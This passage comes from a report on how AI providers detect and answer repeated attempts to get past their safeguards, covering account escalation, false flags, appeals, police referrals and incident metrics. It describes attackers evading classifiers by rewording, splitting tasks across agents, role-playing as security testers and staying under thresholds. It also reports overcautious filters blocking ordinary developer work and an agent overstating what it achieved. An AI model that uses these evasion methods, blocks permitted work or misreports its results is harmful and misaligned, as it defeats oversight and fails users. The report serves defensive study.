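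A provider should keep its count of an account's blocked requests even after a later request is allowed. For logins, NIST suggests that a service ignore a user's earlier failures from the same network address once the user logs in successfully. This makes sense because the correct password is evidence that the failures were typing mistakes. But on an AI service, an allowed request after forty blocks may mean that the attack worked. Resetting the count would then clear account C when the provider has the most reason to investigate it.

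Limits on failed logins also let anyone who knows a person's username lock that person out by entering wrong passwords. NIST recommends waits that grow with repeated failures partly to make this less likely. On an AI service, an attacker usually has to sign in first, so it is harder to add forbidden requests to a stranger's record. But someone with a stolen API key can do it, and so can a rival using a company's public chatbot, if the company doesn't attach user identifiers to requests. Instructions hidden in a document can also count against the owner of an AI agent that reads it, unless the provider excludes such attacks from the owner's total.

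Providers can limit this danger by restricting only the smallest unit they can identify, such as one end user or one key. A wrongly triggered delay does much less damage than a wrongly triggered ban, so mild steps are the least useful to someone trying to harm a victim by triggering them.

### False flags in Codex

Codex shows how escalation can fail for ordinary users. When OpenAI released a new Codex model in February 2026, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said the company would track each account's risk through strikes and expert reviews, and route some high-risk traffic to less capable models. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* warned that this could affect developers and security professionals while the company was still adjusting its classifiers.

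Within a week, a user noticed that Codex had become slower and "very different". A log they posted in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), on the forum Hacker News, showed the older model answering. The user later reported that it had happened again despite verification. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, another user quoted what appears to be a company statement that notices about rerouting were still only planned. If so, OpenAI began rerouting before it could notify users, and those who didn't read their logs could easily have blamed the new model for the worse answers.

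Complaints continued through the spring and summer. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a post on Vaughan's blog about Codex, collected reports from developers who said that OpenAI had flagged them for work on login systems, a machine-learning competition and the layout of a user interface. Vaughan also writes that OpenAI goes further after repeated flags, rerouting every request from an account until the owner gets verified access or the restriction ends.

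A different Codex safeguard failed in a similar way. The reviewer agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox got new instructions on July 9. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that it then began to treat ordinary uploads of code to developers' own private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later. This reviewer judges the agent's actions, not the user's intent, but if its denials had counted towards the user's pressure score, one bad update could have raised thousands of scores at once. A provider should therefore be able to remove all the flags from a faulty version.

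*Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, August 2026) cited reports that flags carried over into unrelated sessions and that some flagged users couldn't complete the verification that was supposed to help them.

By the autumn, users were also reporting bans. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io, 2026) describes people who used AI agents to reverse-engineer the software in their own devices, summarising reporting by the news site 404 Media. Some Codex users received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse", and one of them had been studying Samsung televisions. On October 26, an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and promised a fix. Claude Code users reported refusals but no bans. Some researchers moved to open models on their own computers, where no provider can measure how hard users are pushing.

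These cases prove that wrongful escalation happens, but not how often. Vaughan counted at least ten substantial complaints between April and July, a tiny number for a popular product, though most affected users probably never file one. Users who complain are also describing their own work, and some may leave out what caused the flag. However, OpenAI's figures suggest that its monitor made many mistakes. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 37% of the user prompts and 24% of the answers it flagged were really high-risk. OpenAI accepted such errors to catch more attacks, but acknowledged that they can fill the review queue and delay the discovery of real attackers.

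Escalation can make such errors worse, because each wrongful block raises the account's total, and a higher total can bring more checks and blocks. Vaughan infers from complaints that a flagged Codex session's risk score only goes up, but OpenAI says its account-level checks are temporary. Even temporary checks can last a long time for someone whose job keeps triggering them.

Honest people who are wrongly flagged also learn to behave like attackers. Vaughan advises affected developers to replace words that trigger the classifier and to move security work into short, separate sessions. If many people do this, rewording requests and splitting up work become weaker evidence of an attack, and the pressure signal becomes less reliable for everyone.

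### Making restrictions easier to leave

Responses that rise with the pressure also need to ease when it drops, and the simplest way to do this is to let old evidence count for less over time. OpenAI lifts its additional checks once recent activity no longer meets its criteria and a temporary period has ended, although new risky activity can extend that period. With the fading sum's one-week half-life, an account's total halves every week after the blocks stop.

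Fading helps professionals much less. If a security engineer gets two wrongful flags a day, each worth one point, their total under the same formula levels off at about 20. If restrictions start at 10, the engineer would be restricted within about a week and stay restricted. A shorter half-life of two days would bring the total down to about 6, but attackers could also clear their records sooner.

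Providers can also use separate thresholds for imposing and lifting a restriction, which engineers call hysteresis. A thermostat does this when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off. Suppose a restriction starts at a total of 10 and an account has reached 10.5. If the provider lifts the restriction as soon as the total falls below 10, a pause of about 12 hours is enough to end it, and one more block brings it back. If the provider waits until the total falls to 5, the pause has to last about seven and a half days.

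The gap between the thresholds makes it harder for an attacker to stay just below the line, but it also keeps a harmless user restricted for longer. A wide gap is easier to justify for an extra check that adds a few seconds than for a loss of access. A provider can give severe restrictions a fixed end date and extend them only on new evidence, as long as it doesn't count ordinary work as new evidence.

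### Verified access for professionals

Verified access changes what a provider concludes from the same behaviour. In the earlier sequential test, the filter was twenty times as likely to block an attacker's request as an ordinary user's, so three blocks in a row set off the alarm. If the filter blocks a security professional's harmless requests half as often as an attacker's, the alarm needs ten blocks in a row. The provider has to verify that the person is a professional, because otherwise attackers will claim to be professionals too.

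OpenAI's programme for this, Daybreak, has two tiers. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking code for flaws. Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and gives access to specialised cybersecurity models. After approval, an administrator or user must still switch the programme on, which limits how often the relaxed safeguards apply.

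Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check, stricter account security and a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful to an attacker. They can apply only for Blue, since Red is for approved organisations. Blue has no effect on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so a freelance penetration tester who wants to use those models has no ordinary way to make them refuse less often.

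OpenAI warns verified users that its systems may still block, slow or reroute their requests. It also apologises for a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed some people's access and asked them to reapply. The programme is unavailable in some regions, and support staff can't override a failed verification. A provider that relies on verification to correct false flags won't correct them for people who can't pass the check or don't want to show identification.

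Criminals may also pass the check or take over an approved account. OpenAI acknowledges this risk and keeps monitoring members. Under the February rules, members who frequently sought clearly harmful help could lose their verified access. So a provider still needs a pressure signal for verified accounts, measured against a different baseline of ordinary behaviour.

### Appeals

An appeal can correct mistakes that fading and verification miss, but only if the person knows what they are appealing. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the developer sergeykomlev describes building a tool to export account records from his own company's software. Codex wrote the code without objecting, but about a day later he received a warning for cyber abuse. He appealed and explained the project, but OpenAI upheld the warning without telling him which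 request had caused it or which rule he had broken.

This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had reasons he didn't know about. But a warning is supposed to change behaviour, and he couldn't tell what to change. An attacker who had sent forty forbidden requests would know what the warning was about, so a vague warning mostly leaves innocent people guessing. OpenAI replied that it would pass on his suggestion for clearer explanations but gave no timeline.

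Appeals also have to be decided before the restriction ends. If access returns automatically after seven days, an appeal that takes ten days is useless. The provider can take longer over a permanent block, but it must be able to reverse the decision, which OpenAI currently can't do for a blocked safety identifier. An ordinary complaint doesn't lift a restriction either. OpenAI lets users mark a bad response with a thumbs-down, which may improve its systems later but doesn't immediately remove the checks from their account.

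## Account review: telling attackers from people flagged by mistake

Before a provider bans an account, someone should examine its history, because most flagged accounts will belong to harmless people even if the detector is good. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000,000 accounts belong to attackers. A detector catches 80% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless accounts. It flags 80 attackers and about 5,000 other people, so about 1.6% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes about 850 hours, or a week's work for 21 people.

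In general, if $A$ of $N$ accounts belong to attackers, and the detector has a recall of $r$ and a false positive rate per account of $f$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rA}{rA+f(N-A)}$$

Harmless accounts outnumber attackers by almost 10,000 to 1 here, so the false positive rate matters much more than recall. Catching all 100 attackers would raise precision to only about 2%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to about 14%.

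Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even if the software catches both, it must raise no more than about one false alarm per 100,000 events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, only about 2% of the alarms are real.

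Axelsson also worried about how false alarms affect the people who respond to them. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. In the example above, more than 98% are false. A reviewer who reads 48 cases a day would see about three attackers every four days, and might well start dismissing cases out of habit. The provider can check for this by adding a few known attacks to the queue.

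When attackers are rare, reviewers can also ban more harmless people than attackers, even if they make few mistakes. If they recognise 90% of 80 attackers and wrongly condemn 2% of 5,000 harmless users, they will ban 72 attackers and 100 harmless people.

The review takes about ten and a half hours of work for each attacker on the list. That may still be worthwhile if the attacker wants a biological weapon, but less so if they want to send spam.

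### Persistence as a second test

The provider can shorten the list by reviewing only accounts that keep trying after a block. Suppose this second test keeps 48 of the 80 attackers and 1% of the 5,000 accounts flagged by mistake. The list shrinks to 98 accounts, about half of which belong to attackers, and one person can review it in two days instead of 21 weeks.

| Accounts sent to review | Attackers | Harmless users | Precision | Review time |
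|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged accounts | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% | 847 hours |
| Persistent accounts, if 1% of false flags persist | 48 | 50 | 49% | 16 hours |
| Persistent accounts, if 20% of false flags persist | 48 | 1,000 | 4.6% | 175 hours |

The second test also misses 32 attackers whom the first caught. Some will have given up, but others may have stopped because they got what they wanted. This is another reason to send the most serious requests to review immediately.

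The 1% could be too low, because security engineers, biologists and crime novelists may trip the same filter every working day. In the table's last row, 20% of the false flags persist and precision falls to under 5%. Precision stays at 10% or more only if fewer than about 9% of the false flags persist.

Repeated flags are evidence of an attack only to the extent that the detector doesn't keep flagging the same harmless users, and the false positive rate doesn't show whether it does. Suppose a service with a million harmless users wrongly flags 0.5% of them every week. If the mistakes are random, only about 25 people get flagged two weeks in a row. If the filter flags the same 5,000 professionals each week, all 5,000 look like persistent attackers.

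A provider can measure how often mistaken flags recur by following accounts that reviewers have cleared and counting how many are flagged again within a month. If many are, the provider should treat flags with the same cause as roughly one piece of evidence. Ten flags on a novelist's poisoning scene show little more than one does, but a sign that the account's owner also runs nine other accounts would be a different kind of evidence.

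Reviewers can also record why they cleared someone. If they spend 175 hours on the 1,048 persistent accounts and note that one person is a toxicologist, they needn't repeat that work next week. But an attacker who fools a reviewer once would then be cleared for every later request. The clearance should therefore cover only the subject and level of detail that the reviewer saw, and it should expire.

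### What a reviewer needs besides the number

Suppose account B's forty blocked requests all concern a poison, and its owner says he is writing a thriller. A pressure score can move the account to the top of the queue, but it can't help the reviewer decide whether to believe him. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company's trained reviewers consider the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, because automated systems may miss intent. A useful case file would contain at least four things.

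The first is the text of the requests and the model's answers. The answers can help clarify an ambiguous request such as "the same again, but stronger", which might concern a poison or a cup of coffee. They also show whether the person got any dangerous help, and whether the model itself steered the conversation towards the forbidden subject.

The reviewer also needs to know what share of the person's requests were blocked. Forty blocks among 4,000 requests about plot, dialogue and publishers are much more consistent with writing a thriller than forty blocks among fifty requests. But a small share is not enough to clear anyone by itself, because an attacker can easily add harmless requests.

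Reviewers can probably learn the most from what the person did after each block. A novelist who needs a convincing scene can often manage without the dose, and may accept a version in which the character "mixes something in the sink". Someone who drops the character, the scene and the dialogue but keeps asking for the dose wants that information rather than a story. Reviewers can't see this difference from the scores alone.

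Finally, the file should state the best innocent explanation and what evidence would support it. The person may work in the field, or may have followed the provider's own advice to rephrase. A faulty filter update may have flagged thousands of people that day. Several people may share the account, or someone may have stolen it, in which case a reviewer who looks only at its posts could blame the victim. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a community organiser whose accounts were seized by hackers and then deleted by Meta over alleged child exploitation material.

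It might help to hide the pressure score until the reviewer has read the requests. Someone who first sees "9.4 out of 10" may read an ambiguous sentence as a threat. The score is mainly used to select cases for review, which happens before the reviewer starts reading.

### A legal model for judging repeat offenders

European law already has a list of things to consider before suspending someone for repeated misuse. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The platform has to warn them first, and the suspension may last only for a reasonable time. It must judge each case individually and consider at least:

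- how many such items the person posted in a given period
- what proportion they made up of everything the person posted
- how serious the misuse and its consequences were
- what the person intended, if the platform can tell

The platform must also explain its policy in its terms, with examples of what it takes into account and how long suspensions last.

The Act's factors fit account review on an AI service fairly well. The number of items measures persistence, and the seriousness of the misuse is close to intensity. The proportion protects heavy users, but the Act gives no rule for weighing it against the number. The Act also doesn't list how close someone came to succeeding, which matters more for attempts to get past a safeguard than for posts that are already public.

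Article 23 probably doesn't apply to ordinary private conversations with ChatGPT or Claude, because it covers online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store users' content and spread it to the public. It also exempts most small companies. A social network with a built-in chatbot is a platform for whatever users post there, and a gallery where people publish AI-generated videos may be one too.

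OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists reports under the Act for 2024 and 2025. These reports don't settle whether a chatbot counts as a platform, because the Act's reporting duty also covers many services that aren't platforms. Classing a chatbot as a search engine wouldn't bring it under Article 23 either, because that article doesn't cover search engines.

Even on a platform, few blocked requests would count as manifestly illegal. Under the Act's preamble, content is manifestly illegal if a layperson can see, without any real analysis, that it is illegal, and asking a chatbot how a toxin works is rarely illegal. An AI provider can still voluntarily adopt the four factors, the warning and the time limit.

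### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

A ban depends on whether someone broke the provider's rules, but a referral to the police, which the provider can't take back, depends on whether they are likely to hurt someone.

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether the account had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not refer it to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral.

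The decision was apparently difficult. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the user had described gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees discussed what to do. People who were at the school allege in legal complaints that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

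OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

A graded record would probably not have changed the first decision. The detector had worked, people had read the conversations, and the disagreement was over what the conversations meant. It could have shown whether the requests became more extreme over those days and how the user reacted to refusals. But a user may push hard against a safeguard out of morbid curiosity, or plan a murder without pushing at all. If the complaints are right, the investigators had already reached the right conclusion, so more data would not have helped.

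The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes a magazine article that alleges, without identifying its sources, that the attacker got violent material by presenting it as fiction. If this is true, the safeguards may have blocked few of the attacker's requests, and the account's record might have looked like a novelist's.

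A grade might have helped more after the ban. A referral decision, like a filter's verdict, has only two outcomes, so an account that almost qualified for referral can get the same label as one that was never close. If OpenAI had recorded the case as a near miss and recognised that the second account belonged to the same person, it could have sent that account straight to a reviewer. But OpenAI did not make that connection, so a grade on the first account would not have helped.

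OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the banned account. She also promised better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks of the automated thresholds. OpenAI began loosening the criteria some months before her letter, but Global News reported that the company didn't answer when asked for the exact date. It is unclear whether the new criteria already applied while the attacker was using the second account.

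### Referrals since then

Looser criteria should catch more dangerous people but also send the police to more harmless ones. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Nobody outside the company can estimate what share of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing error rates.

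In one case OpenAI pointed to, police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of discussing, over two months, plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. A graded record could have shown that the conversations continued for two months, but not what he was responding to. Police need both sides of the conversation at least as much as internal reviewers do.

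Anthropic made at least two referrals in the late summer and autumn of 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both. In the San Francisco case, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic banned the account and told the police the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and as of early September he faced no charges.

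In late September, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. About twenty hours later, she told it that she had a new gun. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* that Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages and human reviewers then alerted the police. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

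Measuring persistence would have added little in either case, because one or two messages were alarming enough. Neither user seems to have been trying to get past a safeguard, so a pressure signal that counts only such attempts might have registered nothing. Threats need their own detector, which sends a case to a person without waiting for a total to build up. A severity grade could still have helped reviewers decide which cases to read first. Almost four days passed between the threat in San Francisco and the call to the police, though it isn't public how much of that time the case spent waiting for a reviewer.

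More history might have helped the reviewers interpret the Florida messages. Months of furious entries that led to nothing would have made it more plausible that she was keeping a diary, while a sudden change would have been more worrying. But to check, someone at Anthropic would have had to read much more of what she thought was private.

Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly or against what threshold. He doesn't argue that it should have stayed silent. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) makes the related argument that AI companies should be more open rather than make more reports to the police.

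### Keeping private conversations

Account review requires a provider to keep conversations that people regard as private, which is the most basic objection to it. Employees can read these conversations, thieves can steal them and governments can ask for them. On its transparency page, OpenAI reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests.

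One reply is to keep only the scores, which reveal far less than the text. But a leaked file linking someone's name to a high score for biological weapons could still ruin their career. Reviewers can use scores alone to choose which accounts to review, but they need the text to carry out the review.

A provider could combine the two by storing only scores until an account's total passes a low threshold, then keeping its text too. In the opening example, it would keep the text of about 5,080 accounts instead of a million. But the reviewer would see only later requests, not the ones that first raised the total.

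Another reply is to keep text for a short time, such as the 30 days that Anthropic chose. This works best if the score fades at a similar pace. If someone is blocked at a steady rate and the weight of each block halves every week, blocks more than 30 days old make up only about 5% of their score, so a reviewer can still read the requests behind the rest. If the score never faded, a person could face a ban over requests that nobody could check. However, short retention helps attackers who are patient enough to wait a month between attempts.

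Neither reply works for business customers whose contracts bar the provider from keeping their data. The provider can reject their individual requests, as OpenAI sometimes does, or send the flags to the customer's own staff. A hospital can probably judge its researchers' questions better than an AI company can. But a customer that is the attacker won't report itself, and the provider will have no records to prove the attack or answer an appeal.

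### Research that people avoid

People may also stop asking legitimate questions if they know that a blocked request counts against them. This effect is hard to measure, because a biologist who fears losing her account might avoid a subject, and the provider would see only a fall in blocked requests, which would look like an improvement. The researchers whose reverse engineering Codex blocked did move to open models, which suggests that the effect is real, but they were reacting to blocks and warnings they had received, not to the existence of a record.

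Verified access helps people who can get it. For everyone else, a provider could promise that a few isolated blocks will never lead to more than an extra check, and that nobody will lose an account before a person has read the requests. This only works if the provider keeps the promise and users believe it.

Police referrals may have a different chilling effect. Someone with violent thoughts who hears about the Florida arrest may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help. Referrals might therefore lead to deaths as well as a loss of privacy, though a provider that ignores a specific threat also takes an obvious risk.

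### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, generally stops companies from making fully automated decisions about people if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Exceptions include decisions that the person has explicitly consented to or that are necessary for a contract with them. In those cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A permanent ban from a tool that someone needs for work might count as a significant effect, but a delay of a few seconds is very unlikely to.

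The usual solution is to have a person make the final decision, but that person has to be able to overrule the pressure score. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's automated score could be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. A pressure score might also count as an automated decision if reviewers almost always followed it.

A provider can test whether reviewers are judging flags carefully by comparing the share they uphold with the share it expects to be correct. In the opening example, fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. If reviewers upheld 60% of those flags, either the detector would be far more precise than expected or the reviewers would be approving flags without much thought. Giving each reviewer fewer cases would probably help more than reminding them to be careful.

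### Appeals that can correct a mistake

Appeals are supposed to catch the remaining mistakes, but OpenAI upheld one developer's warning without explanation. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, another developer, horiyuko157, reports an equally vague warning after ordinary work on web pages. A reply on OpenAI's forum suggested an appeal but warned that details of the detection might not be available.

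Social media has had the same problem on a larger scale. Constantin reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now uses AI for more of its bans and appeals, and that over 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review. Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that the five bans journalists raised came from its older tools.

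If Meta's figures are right, replacing the AI with people would make the first decision worse, but the figures don't show that an automated appeal is good enough. For every 1,000 people human staff would have wrongly banned, the AI would still wrongly ban about 870, and a similar system that reviews their appeals using the same evidence may repeat those mistakes. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who didn't make the first decision and who has new information, such as the user's explanation.

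The Digital Services Act follows this approach by barring the online platforms it covers from deciding complaints by automated means alone. It also lets them stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit baseless ones, which would keep determined attackers from flooding the queue.

A provider can also use successful appeals to find where its detector goes wrong. If many come from toxicologists, the provider should change what it expects of toxicologists and recheck similar accounts whose owners never appealed. A low number of appeals is poor evidence that a detector is accurate, because people have little reason to appeal if they don't know why they lost an account or can open another.

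## Using pressure across a whole service in incident response

If a filter blocks 300 unconnected accounts for the same odd phrasing in one afternoon, somebody has probably published a jailbreak, and the filter may not stop the next variation of it. A provider can find such problems by adding up pressure across its whole service. The blocks are weak evidence about any one person, but the provider doesn't have to decide whether anyone is guilty.

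### Four measures to watch

The simplest service-wide measure is the number of attempts per million requests. Suppose blocked attempts rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a day while traffic doubles from 10 million to 20 million requests. The rate has fallen from 200 to 150 per million, although the raw count suggests a growing problem. One person with a script can send 50,000 attempts overnight, so the provider should also count accounts or clusters of related requests.

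A provider that stores scores can also watch the share of requests just under the threshold, for example between 0.80 and 0.90 if the filter blocks at 0.90. People who keep rewording a blocked request usually stop once they get an answer, so their last attempt often scores just below the threshold. If the share doubles while the filter and the customers stay the same, attackers may be learning what gets through. The increase could also have a harmless cause, such as toxicology students preparing for exams, so someone has to read a sample of the requests.

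Tries per success is the number of attempts divided by the number that worked. If 10,000 attempts produce ten known successes, attackers need about 1,000 tries for each success. A fall to 200 would mean the safeguard is weakening, even if the number of blocks hasn't changed. But the provider can count only the successes it knows about. If it finds only half of them, attackers need half as many tries as it estimates.

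The average time from first probe to detection also makes a service look better than it is. Investigators calculate it by starting from an attack they caught and looking for the earliest related request. The average therefore leaves out attacks that nobody catches, and a provider that deletes its records after 30 days can't measure a delay longer than that. A service that catches only clumsy attackers could still report an average of four days.

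The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers track similar figures after release, including how well detection works, how sophisticated attacks are becoming and how often interventions succeed.

### When blocks fall

Suppose a filter blocked 80 attacks in May and 40 in June. A graph of blocks would look the same whether the attackers had given up or had found a wording that works, since requests that get past the filter look like ordinary traffic.

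Attackers already try to produce the second result against security products. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether these products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until none did. The makers of those products would have seen detections fall as the malware became more dangerous.

The filter may also have changed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that let through more harmless questions and, in testing, cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Someone who didn't know about the update might have concluded that most of the attackers had left. The count of blocks also falls if a provider covertly limits the model's help instead of refusing. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Anthropic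 briefly did this for AI research on Fable 5.

A second detector can help to separate these explanations if it works differently from the first. The filter might read single requests, for example, while the second detector reads finished sessions overnight. Ecologists use the same idea to count the fish in a lake: they mark and release one catch, then see what share of a later catch has marks. If the filter finds $n_1$ attacks, the second detector finds $n_2$, and $m$ attacks appear on both lists, the estimated total is

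$$N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

| | Filter finds | Second detector finds | Both find | Estimated total | Filter's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 80 | 50 | 40 | 100 | 80% |
| June, if attackers left | 40 | 25 | 20 | 50 | 80% |
| June, if attackers found a way through | 40 | 50 | 20 | 100 | 40% |

The filter's count is 40 in both versions of June. The second detector shows whether there are fewer attacks or the filter is missing more of them. The method assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes and reviewers have removed the false alarms. If the same disguise fools both detectors, the estimate will be too low, which is a good reason to make them as different as possible.

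Reading a random sample of allowed requests doesn't depend on any detector, but it is a weak test for rare attacks. If reviewers read 3,000 requests and find no attacks, they can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1 in 1,000 of the allowed requests. On a service with 100 million requests a day, there could still be almost 100,000 attacks a day. Reviewers will find more attacks by concentrating on requests just below the threshold, while still reading a small random sample to catch attacks that every detector scores low.

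Some evidence comes from outside the service. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources among the places where its investigators get leads. If the number of blocked requests falls while a jailbreak for the same model is circulating on a forum, the drop may mean that more attacks are getting past the safeguards.

### From detection to reconstruction

The number of blocked requests may not rise during a serious attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a 2025 campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work. The attackers built software that split each intrusion into small tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers told Claude that they worked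 for security companies and were testing defences.

According to Anthropic, the campaign was eventually detected because the activity was sustained. At its peak, it ran at several operations per second, which no person could match. A signal that counted only blocked requests might have stayed low, because the attackers had used role-play to persuade Claude to help. Adding up mildly suspicious scores across sessions would have been more likely to expose the campaign, especially when combined with the speed of the requests. Anthropic doesn't give the date of the first request, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took.

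After detection, the provider has to contain an attack whose size it doesn't yet know. Anthropic spent ten days mapping this one, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Graded logs can help investigators decide which of several hundred linked accounts to examine first. They also make it easier to choose a lower threshold for a few days instead of switching the feature off for everyone.

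Engineers then repair the safeguard. They can test the repair on old attempts whose text was saved, particularly those that got through and similar ones that nearly did. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. A successful repair should raise the number of attempts per successful attack. But if every block counts as an attempt, a filter that merely blocks more harmless requests will also raise that number, so engineers should count only confirmed attacks.

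The last step is to reconstruct what happened, including who used the weakness before anyone noticed it. A log of verdicts lists all those requests as passes. Scores let investigators start with the passes that came closest to the threshold and the accounts whose scores had been falling. Investigators also need to establish what the attackers achieved, and an AI agent's report is poor evidence of that. Claude often overstated its findings during the campaign, sometimes claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Anthropic could validate only a handful of successful intrusions.

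By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the campaign's methods spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

### The Fable 5 bypass

The best-known safeguard incident of 2026 began with a report of one bypass, and there was no public evidence that attacks had increased. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account. The company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability.

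The US government learned of Amazon's report and, on June 12, applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone.

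Anthropic's later tests supported its claim that the bypass was minor. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, almost three weeks after the suspension.

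Someone who kept trying could still get past a 99% block rate, but Anthropic expects the few answers that are not blocked to lack the detail an attacker would need.

The repair, a new classifier, also blocked even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, to stop a technique that gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Fable 5 already had a wide safety margin, so someone who got slightly past the classifiers would reach only low-risk material. In Anthropic's view, the jailbreaks reported by then had reached only this margin or, at most, slightly beyond it. Anthropic doesn't publish how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks. If it were one more in every 1,000 requests on a service with 10 million coding requests a day, users would face 10,000 more interruptions a day.

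At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost every biology query. After the August update, Anthropic still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. The company adjusted its safety interventions again when it released Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Neither of Anthropic's posts about the bypass gives the number of people who had tried it. That number would have helped show whether the government was reacting to a demonstration or to an attack already under way, though it wouldn't have settled the dispute, since one skilled attacker can do great harm. Anthropic could probably have found out. It keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, and the model had been public for only three days, so a search for similar prompts could have covered every request since its release.

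The months since then are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's September report, which covers misuse up to August, includes only one case involving Fable or Mythos models, and it was illicit distillation. The safeguards may have driven attackers to other models, or the most capable attackers may have avoided detection. Fable 5 was also available for only about nine weeks of that period.

### How bad the hole is and how hard people push

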